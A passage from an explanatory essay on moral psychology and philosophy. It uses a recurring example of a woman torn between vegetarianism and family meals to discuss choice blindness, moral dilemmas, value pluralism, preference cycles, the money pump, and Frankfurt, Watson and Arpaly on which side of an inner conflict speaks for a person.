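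Webb and Sheeran's figures show that persuading people to intend something changes what they do, but by less than someone who took intentions at face value would expect. The figures are average shifts on two different scales, 0.66 for intentions and 0.36 for conduct, so they don't show that people carry out about half of what they intend. Nor do they give the proportion of people who failed to act or the proportion of their intentions that came to nothing. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* adds that how well intentions predict conduct is a poor guide to how much changing people's intentions will change their conduct. Intentions can predict conduct well simply because people intend to go on doing what they already do.

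### Whether people keep the values they profess

All this research assumes that when people act, they still hold roughly the views they gave researchers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this assumption with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime.

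The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over some of the statements on the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and came away, leaving the opposite statements beside her original marks. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments ought to be *forbidden* to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they ought to be *permitted* to. The researchers then asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

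Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only at the end that something had felt wrong. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking.

The people who missed the reversals were not indifferent to the questions. The missed reversals had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even people who had marked 1 or 9 missed the reversal about a third of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at spotting the reversals.

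Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated it in a variety of areas, so it is unlikely to be limited to one park in Sweden.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who can argue for either side have no real view, because this would mean that about half the Swedish population had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They are equally reluctant to conclude that rating scales are meaningless. There are less drastic explanations. The participants had good reason to trust marks they had just made themselves, and they could defend an answer without being converted to it. Many of the questions also have reasonable arguments on both sides, so someone who cares about both privacy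 and safety can give honest reasons for permitting surveillance or for forbidding it. Because the researchers revealed the trick at the end, nobody knows whether any of the new opinions would have lasted.

The experiment shows that a single mark on a form is weak evidence of a settled value. Someone who ticks "eating meat is wrong" on Monday and eats lamb on Sunday may have acted against her values, or she may not have held a firm view on either day. Research on intentions supports this. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention and conduct correlated at 0.60 for people whose intentions were stable over time and at 0.27 for people whose intentions were not. Anna has gone without meat in her own kitchen for years, which is better evidence of a settled value than a tick on a form.

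### Saying and doing as hurdles of different height

A gap can also be an artefact of comparing something easy with something hard. The best-known example is a 1934 study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere. He had travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited more than 200 hotels and restaurants, only one of which treated them discourteously. Yet when he wrote to ask whether the establishments would accept Chinese guests, many replied that they would not.

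For decades psychologists cited LaPiere's 1934 study as proof that attitudes don't predict behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that this was a misreading. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) describes the study as relatively robust but impossible to replicate today.

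The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in 1963 and denied that the hotel keepers had been inconsistent. It takes much more prejudice to turn away a polite, well-dressed couple standing at the desk with their luggage than to turn away an imagined guest by letter. Campbell compared the two refusals to hurdles of different heights. A mildly prejudiced hotel keeper clears the low hurdle by refusing in writing but fails to clear the high one. An inconsistent hotel keeper would be one who welcomed Chinese guests by letter and then refused them in person.

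To see how this applies to a moral norm, suppose that 70 people out of 100 endorse one, 30 act on it, and all 30 of those are endorsers. Prestwich (2015) describes how Orbell and Sheeran divided people by whether they intended to do something and whether they did it. A similar table works here:

| | Act on the norm | Don't act on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the norm | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Don't endorse it | 0 | 30 | 30 |
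| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Campbell would call nobody in the table inconsistent, although 40 people appear to be failing to live by their values. All 100 can be ranked by how much they care about what the norm protects. The first 30 care enough to endorse the norm and act on it, the next 40 care enough only to endorse it, and the last 30 do neither. This one ranking explains every answer and every action, because acting on the norm takes more concern than endorsing it. Campbell would see inconsistency if people acted on the norm without endorsing it, and nobody in the table does.

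The correlation between endorsing and acting in this table is (30 × 30 − 40 × 0) / √(70 × 30 × 30 × 70), or about 0.43. So even when everyone fits perfectly on a single scale, the correlation can be well below 1 simply because more people endorse than act. Conner and Norman give an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later conduct. The match is a coincidence, since most of those studies didn't use yes-or-no questions, but it shows that we can tell little from a moderate correlation about whether people are being inconsistent.

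Whether Campbell's reply excuses the 40 depends on what they endorsed. The hotel keepers had wrongly predicted to LaPiere what they would do, but they had not said that they ought to refuse Chinese guests. Suppose, however, that the 40 had each agreed with the statement "I ought to decline meat, even when my family is eating it." That statement is about the high hurdle itself, so they fail by their own standard when they don't clear it. They still fail by that standard if Campbell is right, as he may well be, that they don't clear it because they care enough to say the words but too little to act on them when acting is hard.

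A defender of Campbell could answer that ticking "I ought to" is no harder than ticking anything else, so it is still only a low hurdle. This is a fair point about people who tick the box without meaning it. They haven't concluded that they ought to, so they belong with the 30 who don't endorse the norm. But others who agree with the statement may mean it, and a researcher would have to find out how many don't.

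### What a measurement has to include

Suppose a researcher goes back and interviews the 40 people. All the numbers that follow are invented. Eight say they thought the norm was a fine ideal but never considered themselves bound by it. Six accepted it with exceptions and ate meat on an occasion that was one of them, as Anna did on the Sunday when her grandmother was ill. Five had changed their minds since filling in the form. Four didn't know there was meat in the dish. That leaves 17 people, fewer than half of the 40, with a real gap between what they profess and what they do.

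To get from 40 to 17, the researcher has to ask people about their own conduct on the kind of occasion in question. "Is regularly eating meat bad?" is too general. She has to ask more than once, including as close to the act as she can without influencing it, because Hall's participants could defend opposite answers within minutes and Batson's students sometimes revised their standards after acting. She also needs to know what people believed they were eating and whether they could have refused. Finally, she has to match each person's answers with that person's conduct, which nobody could do for the students who flipped a coin.

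The researcher must also observe the conduct or check it against a record. The professors' emails suggest that some of the 30 people who say they act on the norm don't. Any of them who sincerely endorse it would add to the 17 who endorse the norm but don't act on it. Even then, a believer in revealed preference could say that the 17 value something else more.

Anna would probably be among them, since her verdict was about that very lunch and she still held it as she ate.

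## Conflicts among a person's own values

If Anna had kept Saturday's resolution and passed the lamb along, she would not have acted against her judgement. But she would still have missed out on fully sharing a meal she values, and she might have gone home feeling that she had let her family down. More willpower would not have helped, because her two values conflict. Many moral philosophers have suspected that a person in this position has made a mistake somewhere, because they thought two genuine moral requirements could not be incompatible.

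### Williams and the argument from "ought"

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, sets out the reasoning behind this suspicion and then rejects it. His essay there, "Ethical Consistency", dates from 1965. Let a be refusing meat and b be taking a full part in the family meal. The reasoning goes like this:

1. I ought to do a.
2. I ought to do b.
3. I cannot do both a and b.
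4. From 1 and 2, I ought to do both a and b.
5. From 3, it is not the case that I ought to do both a and b.

Step 4 relies on what Williams calls the *agglomeration principle*, that if I ought to do one thing and ought to do another, I ought to do both. Step 5 relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Step 3 is a plain fact, so anyone who accepts both principles must give up step 1 or step 2 and conclude that one of Anna's obligations only seemed real.

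Williams keeps "ought implies can" and drops agglomeration. He points out that someone who understands her situation thinks that she ought to do *each* of two things, not that she ought to do both, and she can do each. Many other attitudes also fail to combine. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams claims only that the agglomeration principle isn't self-evident and that moral thought looks more realistic without it, not that he has disproved it.

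Williams deals in the same way with Agamemnon, the Greek commander who has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon has two separate duties, to further the expedition and not to kill his daughter, and only the circumstances prevent him from carrying out both. So there is no contradiction, even though he apparently both ought and ought not to kill her. Williams opposed the view that one of the two demands is defeated and cancelled, which would mean that Agamemnon never faced a real dilemma (Fives, 2024).

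Regret is Williams' main reason for thinking the losing demand survives. He starts by comparing beliefs with desires. If Anna believes that lunch starts at one and that her brother will be there for the start, she will drop one of these beliefs when she finds out his train arrives at two, and lose only an error. But a thirsty man in a comfortable chair doesn't want a drink any less when he notices the drinks are across the room, and if he stays in his chair he may be sorry later that he went without.

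Williams thinks moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. If Anna refuses the roast, she may regret the slight to her grandmother and try to make it up to her, even though she is sure she acted for the best. On a theory on which the losing obligation was never real, she should feel only relief at having avoided a mistake.

One could object that her regret is irrational, or merely natural distress at upsetting someone. Williams answers with the case of a man who breaks a promise while acting for the best. His regret can't be mere natural distress, because he would not feel it unless he thought that promises mattered morally. Most people would also find his regret reassuring, as a sign that he takes his promises seriously.

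It is less clear that regret shows the man did something he ought not to have done. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that a person can owe an apology without having done wrong. If Anna misses lunch to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, she should ring her grandmother to apologise, but hardly anyone would say she ought to have gone to the lunch. So regret is good evidence that the losing consideration still counts for something, but weaker evidence that it was still an obligation. Because a losing consideration can still count, Anna's refusing the roast for the animal's sake doesn't show that she has stopped valuing the lunches.

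If Anna asks a friend what she ought to do, she is asking for a decision. Williams notes that the friend could tell her to go to the pictures and give morality a rest, which would answer her question without reporting her moral obligations. The friend can't sensibly answer "both", but that doesn't show that only one of the obligations applies. "Refuse the lamb" tells her which obligation to act on without denying that she has the other.

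A more technical difficulty is that people often need to combine their obligations. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows the example of Smith, whose country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight, so he ought to perform the alternative service. In standard logics of obligation, however, he can reach that conclusion only by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen proposes that people may combine obligations whenever they can fulfil both. This lets Smith draw his conclusion and preserves what Williams wanted while giving up very little, since Anna still doesn't have to conclude that she ought to do the impossible.

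### Marcus on consistent rules

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas can arise even when a person's rules are consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. In her example, two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones, so a red ace and a black two each beat the other. By this definition the rules are still consistent, because the players might shuffle the pack so that no such pair ever comes up.

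Anna's values pass this test, because a different menu would let her satisfy both. Williams describes a man whose values would fail it, because he thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also thinks he ought to go foxhunting.

Marcus thought that a doctor with two patients in equal need ought to save each of them, even if he can't save both. Greenspan (1983) agrees with Marcus that the doctor's problem isn't uncertainty about which patient to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a similar case, in which a guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Sophie's obligations to her two children come from the same moral rule, so she could not resolve the conflict by ranking her moral rules.

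Marcus' definition of consistency is easy to satisfy, because two values that clash every day of a person's life still count as consistent if they would not clash in some imaginary world. She therefore added that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts are rare.

R. M. Hare would have told Anna to amend her principles instead, perhaps to "eat no meat except at family meals". Williams objects that if she did this, the same lunch could never trouble her again. Some people do learn from a conflict that their principle was too simple, but Anna may learn that she should avoid such lunches because both requirements apply to them.

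### Whether one value ranks the rest

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values that don't all reduce to one. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued for it in a 1958 lecture on liberty. He thought that people's ultimate aims, such as liberty and equality, can conflict, and that no single scale measures them all. Even a perfectly wise person would therefore have to give up some things of value.

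The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1977), in *The Fragmentation of Value*, distinguishes several sources of value, including obligations to particular people, rights that everyone has, the general welfare, and a person's commitment to her own projects. He doubts that a general system of priorities could settle conflicts between them, whether or not it reduced them to a single measure. He thinks a person who knows all the facts sometimes still can't combine her reasons into one verdict. She can't call them evenly balanced either, because only comparable quantities can balance. Nagel thinks her choice needn't be arbitrary, because people can show good judgement without being able to fully justify it.

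*Monists* reply that one underlying value ranks all the others. John Stuart Mill, for example, held that when obligations conflict, people can decide between them by asking which course would produce more happiness. Anna would compare her grandmother's hurt feelings with the lamb's suffering and lost life. This gives her an answer whenever she can estimate the amounts.

Pluralists can appeal to regret here too. If happiness is all that matters, someone who picks the larger amount has lost nothing, just as nobody regrets taking £10 instead of £5. Monists have a good answer when the gain and the loss fall on different individuals, because the benefit to the lamb doesn't console Anna's grandmother. They have more trouble with choices within one life, because someone who gives up music for medicine may miss the music even if medicine has made her happier.

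A person can also hold that we should always act on the stronger reasons, without holding that all reasons come from one value. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes this position with the example of someone who must break a promise to save a life. The reason to save the life is stronger, so only saving the life is required. The position handles this case well, but it assumes that either one side's reasons are stronger or the two sides are exactly equal, which Nagel denies.

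Ruth Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, takes a position between the two camps. Most people would easily rank a stranger's life above a pair of dry shoes, although morality and comfort aren't measured in the same units. Chang argues that more comprehensive values, for which people have no names, can combine two conflicting values and determine how to resolve the conflict. A person can choose well without having such a value in mind, for example by following someone else's advice.

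### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Two options may not be equally good even when neither seems better. For example, Anna, at eighteen, might be choosing between training as a vet and training as a teacher, and neither seems better to her. An extra £100 a year would make the vet's career better than it was, so if the two careers had been exactly equal, it would now be better than teaching. But Anna is still undecided, so they weren't equal.

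Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz argued from such cases that some options are incomparable. Chang thinks Anna's two careers are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Chang argues that hard cases can still be comparable, using Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. Mozart was plainly more creative than a dreadful painter, so those two are comparable. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the dreadful one up to Michelangelo. One small improvement seems unlikely to turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. So Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too, even if neither was more creative than the other.

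The argument is weak because many bad arguments have the same form. For example, no single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one who isn't bald, yet some men are bald and others aren't. John Broome, an economist and philosopher, proposes instead that "better than" is vague, so in some cases it is neither true nor false that the vet's career is better. Anna might also not know enough about the two careers. The argument still shows that being torn between two options is not the same as finding them equal, so someone who tells Anna to toss a coin because "it's all the same to you" has misunderstood her.

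### Orderly values and a disorderly chooser

Anna is now older and has three job offers. Job A is campaigning for an animal charity at the other end of the country. Job B is reception work for a vet who lives near her parents. Job C is making violins in a workshop an hour away. She cares about helping animals, being close to her family and doing skilled work.

| Judged only by | Best | Middle | Worst |
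|---|---|---|---|
| Helping animals | A | B | C |
| Closeness to family | B | C | A |
| Skilled work | C | A | B |

Anna decides to compare the jobs in pairs and to prefer whichever does better on most of her values. A beats B on animals and skill, B beats C on animals and family, and C beats A on family and skill. She now prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a preference cycle, even though each row is a consistent ranking.

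The same thing can happen in an election, where it is called Condorcet's paradox. *A re-interpretation of the normative foundations of majority* describes three voters who rank three options as in Anna's table. A majority prefers each option to one of the others, but no option beats both of the others.

Anna could escape the cycle by adding up scores, because numerical totals can't form a cycle. If each job gets 3 points for coming first on a value, 2 for second and 1 for third, all three jobs tie with 6 points. If she decides that helping animals should count double, A scores 9, B scores 8 and C scores 7. But this method requires her to decide how much each value counts relative to the others, and Berlin and Nagel doubted that people can always do this. Comparing two jobs by counting how many values favor each one doesn't require such weights, but it can produce a cycle.

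### Looking for cycles in experiments

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that economists' theory of utility can't describe many real preferences, even approximately, because it requires that preferences never form a cycle. In his experiment, 62 college students compared three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. As with Anna's jobs, each partner beat one of the others on two of the three qualities. Seventeen students' answers formed a cycle, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction that would result from choosing the partner who was better on more qualities.

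This is suggestive but not conclusive. Someone who answered three such questions by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, and 17 out of 62 is only slightly more than that. Coin-tossing would not make all the cycles run in the same direction, but students who leaned towards each answer in that cycle and sometimes wavered might well produce this pattern.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed May's experiment among those that had found no significant departure from orderly preferences. He set out to produce cycles that wavering could not explain, by asking the same people the same questions many times. He used five gambles:

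| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's prize as a number but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in chance and pick the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, so they would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But he expected them to prefer e to a, because the difference in chance between those two is too large to miss.

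Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers showed this tendency. Each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six showed cycles, which were statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

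In a second experiment, 36 students compared applicants to a college, and Tversky retested 15 whose choices suggested cycles. Their choices formed a cycle in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people who had orderly rankings but sometimes wavered. None of the 15 realised that their choices had formed cycles, and one of them, when shown his choices, said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

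Tversky deliberately picked people who were likely to show cycles, so we can't estimate from his results how common cycles are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, write that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

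A further difficulty is that Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Suppose Anna's ranking of the jobs never contains a cycle but changes with her mood. On a third of mornings she ranks them A, B, C, on another third B, C, A, and on the rest C, A, B. She then chooses A over B on two-thirds of mornings, B over C on two-thirds, and C over A on two-thirds, so by Tversky's definition she has a cycle.

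His published figures allow a rough check on this explanation. Any orderly ranking of the five gambles can agree with at most four of the five preferences that make up the cycle. Each student made 100 choices across those five pairs, so a student whose rankings were always orderly should make at most about 80 choices that fit the cycle, however often the ranking changed. Three of the eight students exceeded this, with 82, 85 and 85, but margins this small are hard to distinguish from chance.

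Later tests have mostly contradicted the rule Tversky thought people were using. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any version of it, and *Risky decision making* (2016) concludes that the earlier evidence of systematic cycles was not decisive. The subject is still open, and Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare explanations in which people weigh all the information with explanations in which they ignore some of it. Lasting preference cycles are therefore possible but hard to demonstrate, even in people whom a researcher has selected for them.

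### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences do harm is the *money pump*. Anna prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. An agency has placed her in A and charges £10 for each move to another job. She pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A. She has lost £30 and is in the job she started with, and the agency can repeat the process.

The simplest reply is that Anna can refuse. Preferring C to A gives her a reason to swap, but she also has a reason to stop paying someone who is leading her in a circle. Refusing saves her money, but it means turning down a swap she would have thought worth £10 on its own.

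She could also plan ahead. Suppose she knows about all three offers, and that refusing any one of them ends the trading. She would accept the last offer if she reached it, so accepting the second would leave her back in job A, £30 poorer. She would rather stay in job C, having paid £10, so she will refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays £10 once for a job she prefers to job A.

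But planning ahead fails if the agency keeps making offers even after Anna refuses, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. In this version, the agency will make three offers whatever she does, each time offering the job she prefers to her current one. She will accept the third offer. Accepting the second will therefore leave her one swap further round the cycle than refusing it would. She prefers each job in the cycle to the one before it, so she will accept that offer too. When the first offer comes, she can foresee that accepting will leave her with A after three payments, while refusing will leave her with B after two. She prefers A to B, so she accepts and loses her £30 even though she planned ahead.

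To avoid this, she would have to settle on a plan at the start, such as keeping job A, and stick to it when the offers came. This is the kind of resolution Holton described, and keeping it would take strength of will.

A different reply is that a person can be exploitable without being irrational. Tversky doubted that his students had been irrational. Comparing complicated options is hard, so people use shortcuts that usually come close to what they really prefer. These shortcuts fail when someone designs the options to defeat them, as Tversky did, but people don't usually face such options.

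Inconsistent preferences can sometimes lead a person to buy something he likes less than what he first wanted. Tversky describes a man who wants the basic version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and each time the extra cost looks small beside the price of the car. Without anyone having to study his preferences, he ends up with a car that costs $2,593 and would now prefer the basic one.

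The money pump shows that Anna's three preferences can leave her worse off by her own standards, since she could have had job A for nothing. It doesn't show which preference she should give up, or settle the separate dispute over whether people are required to be coherent.

### Which conflicts better thinking would remove

Some conflicts depend on a false belief. The thirsty man's conflict disappears if he finds a bottle beside his chair. Anna assumes her grandmother would be hurt if she refused the roast, but a phone call might show that her grandmother wouldn't mind.

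Other conflicts arise because someone has stated a value too simply. A woman who tells herself that she must keep every promise will feel torn when she has to miss a lunch to save a life. On reflection, she may realise that she never thought a promise to come to lunch was binding in an emergency. One sign of this is that she feels she owes her host an explanation but doesn't feel she has betrayed him. If she still feels she owes him more than an explanation after thinking it through, she probably holds both values.

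With a preference cycle, it helps to look at all the options together and ask how much each value matters, not just how many values favour each option. Tversky cites evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to revise their choices. If Anna settles on an order for the three jobs and still accepts it a week later, her cycle probably came from how she compared them. If the order keeps changing, her values may not determine a single order.

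When only two options are left, it is useful to test whether a small improvement to one would settle the choice. If an extra £100 a year is enough to make Anna choose veterinary training, the two careers were already nearly equal. If neither £100 nor £500 makes a difference, further weighing is unlikely to reveal that one career is better. She should find out more about both careers before relying on this test, because ignorance can produce the same indecision.

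Thinking can't help the doctor or Sophie in any of these ways. They know the facts, and nothing in the rule they are trying to follow favours one patient or one child over the other. Anna's position on Sunday is less extreme. But if she rings her grandmother and learns that refusing the roast would hurt her badly, and she still cares about the lamb, she has nothing left to work out. Unless she can persuade her mother to cook lentils instead, she will have to choose between her grandmother's feelings and her concern for the lamb.

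## Which side of an inner conflict speaks for the person

Anna could become consistent either by refusing the lamb or by no longer thinking that she should. So she, or a friend who wants to help her, has to decide which side speaks for her. Philosophers have looked for the answer in what a person wants to want, what she judges best, and what she would want if she knew more.

### What a person wants to want

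Anna wishes that the smell of roast lamb did not appeal to her. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that second-order desires like this one distinguish people from other animals. He was most interested in *second-order volitions*. Someone has one when she wants a certain desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats drug addicts has a second-order desire but no such volition if he wants to feel their craving, in order to understand them, without wanting it to move him to take the drug. Frankfurt called a creature without any second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

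Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take it and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. According to Frankfurt, he has made that desire more truly his own, so he can sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore his craving if it faded. He can't help taking the drug, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely and may be responsible for it, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

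When Anna gives in to her appetite, she is like the unwilling addict, except that she could have resisted. On Frankfurt's account, her wish to refuse the lamb speaks for her. If she were pleased with her appetite for lamb and would miss it, eating the same lunch would count as expressing her will.

But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that adding it to a conflict just increases the number of contenders. Anna may want not to give in to her appetite, and also want to be someone who enjoys her family's cooking without a fuss. A third-order desire could settle the conflict between these, but then we would have to ask why that desire has authority, and so on without end.

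Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and argued that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with one of her desires, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the person should stop where she does.

In a 1987 paper Frankfurt gave a better answer. He compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever but has a reason to stop once he is confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a person is *wholehearted* when she has settled where she stands and expects that more reflection would not unsettle her. She may still feel the rejected desire, but she no longer considers acting on it. Frankfurt later added that she need only be satisfied with her position, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. Peeters accepts in *Frankfurt on Identification and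 Satisfaction* that these ideas stop the regress, but thinks that identification asks too much of a person and satisfaction too little.

The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and confidence after several checks is evidence of having found it. It isn't clear what Anna's confidence would be evidence of, and she might have stopped questioning herself because she was tired. Wholeheartedness is also of little use to people who are still divided, and they most need an answer. Frankfurt himself said that a person with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition. Anna is in this position if she wants both concern for animals and love for her grandmother to guide her on Sunday.

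### What a person judges best

Watson proposed that valuing something differs from wanting it because the two have different sources. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Each wants to do something they see no value in at all, rather than something whose value they think is outweighed by the reasons against it.

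The same division can last a lifetime. Watson contrasted a celibate who thinks sex is good but a celibate life is better with a man who believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The celibate gives up something he thinks is good, while the second man thinks he loses nothing by abstaining, however strong and lasting his desires are.

Watson distinguished a person's *valuational system*, the considerations that lead her to judge what is best, all things considered, from her *motivational system*, the considerations that move her to act. In a free agent, the first governs the second. On this account, Anna's judgement speaks for her because she makes it from the standpoint she uses to assess everything else, including her appetites.

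This gives Watson a natural place to stop the regress. Anna can reject one of her values only on the basis of others she keeps. If she set them all aside at once, she would have no standpoint from which to reject anything. Watson also thought his account was truer to how people decide, since they usually ask which action is worth doing and rarely ask which of their desires they would like to act on.

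For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Her judgements about what is worthwhile don't count if a passing desire has influenced them. If Anna thinks on Saturday and again on Monday that she should refuse, but thinks at the table that one slice is fine, Watson would take her Saturday and Monday judgement to reflect her values.

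Guilt doesn't necessarily reflect a person's values either. Watson described someone whose guilt about moving away from her family comes only from her upbringing, and someone who recoils from divorce while seeing no reason to stay married. People express such feelings in terms of right and wrong, but feelings that don't reflect what a person now thinks are no more part of her values than hunger is.

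For Anna, this could count against either side. She might go to the lunches only because staying away makes her feel guilty, in which case her family's traditions are not among her values. But she might have just picked up her unease about meat from years of eating with vegetarian colleagues. To find out, a friend would have to ask her at a quiet moment what she is prepared to defend.

One difficulty for Watson, which he admitted in 1987, is that a person can fully embrace an action she doesn't judge best, without feeling that an alien force has overcome her. Austin's diner, who calmly took two portions of ice cream, may be an example. A more serious difficulty is that a person's considered judgement can be much worse than the feelings it opposes.

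### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience torments him. He has grown up believing that people can own slaves, and he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who has done him no harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men looking for runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for being weak.

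Philosophers call this *inverse akrasia*, which means doing the right thing against one's own mistaken judgement. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) made the episode famous among philosophers. Bennett pointed out that Huck can give several arguments for handing Jim over but none against it. He has only a feeling that makes him go slow and then feel sick.

Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who also felt a conflict between his principles and his sympathy but followed his principles. Himmler told his generals that it was glorious to have carried out mass murder and remained decent, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor blamed on this conflict. More self-control would have made Huck act worse, and less would have made Himmler act better, which is the opposite of the effect that advocates of self-control usually hope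 for.

Bennett's third example was Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saved will rejoice to see it. Edwards seems to have felt no pity that conflicted with this teaching. He had less inner conflict than either Huck or Himmler, but Bennett thought his morality was worse than Himmler's.

Bennett recommended using sympathy and principles to correct each other, rather than simply following one's feelings. A mother may do wrong if she gives in to sympathy and doesn't hand her frightened child to the doctor, and principles protect people from acting badly when their sympathy fails. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and after what he saw there, including a man choking to death on gas, he could no longer accept that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But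 Bennett thought that the horrors of the Second World War should not have turned Allied soldiers into pacifists.

On Bennett's view, Huck did a good thing irrationally. An early reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), pointed out that this view implies irrationality defeats reason when sympathy defeats morality. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly denied this, arguing in a 2000 paper that acting against one's own best judgement can be more rational than following it.

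Her main example, set out in the blog post *acting rationally* (2019), is Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who judges that she should finish her degree. But her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't suit her interests. She never considers these facts when she deliberates, yet they are making her restless and unhappy. One day she leaves on an impulse and thinks herself irrational for it. She cannot say why she left until years later. Arpaly holds that Emily was more rational to leave than she would have been to stay, because she left for good reasons that she had not taken into account when she judged that she should stay.

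Arpaly argued that someone can act on her reasons without knowing what they are, in reply to the objection that Emily was merely lucky. Her example was a tennis player who has no time to deliberate before she hits the ball. Spectators still call the shot brilliant, and they don't mean it was lucky. People also change their minds without deliberating, when evidence they have taken in over months finally makes something obvious.

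Arpaly's claim is about how to assess a person's degree of irrationality, and isn't advice to ignore one's own judgement. Nobody could follow such advice, because once Emily concluded that she ought to leave, she would judge leaving best. Arpaly writes, in a book quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), that following her best judgement can make a person "significantly irrational", while acting against it would make her only trivially so.

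On Arpaly's reading, Huck can't betray Jim because he has spent weeks taking in evidence that Jim is a person like himself. He therefore acts for the reason that makes his act right. Arpaly contrasts him with Ron, a Jewish extremist who wants to kill a woman and spares her only because she is Jewish. Ron also does the right thing, but he deserves no credit for it.

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) used inverse akrasia to argue against any theory that identifies the "real self" with reflective reason or higher-order volitions. If Huck's real self were his conscience, then Jim's rescue happened in spite of him, and we should not praise him for it. They proposed that an action reflects on a person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and don't conflict with others that are equally deep.

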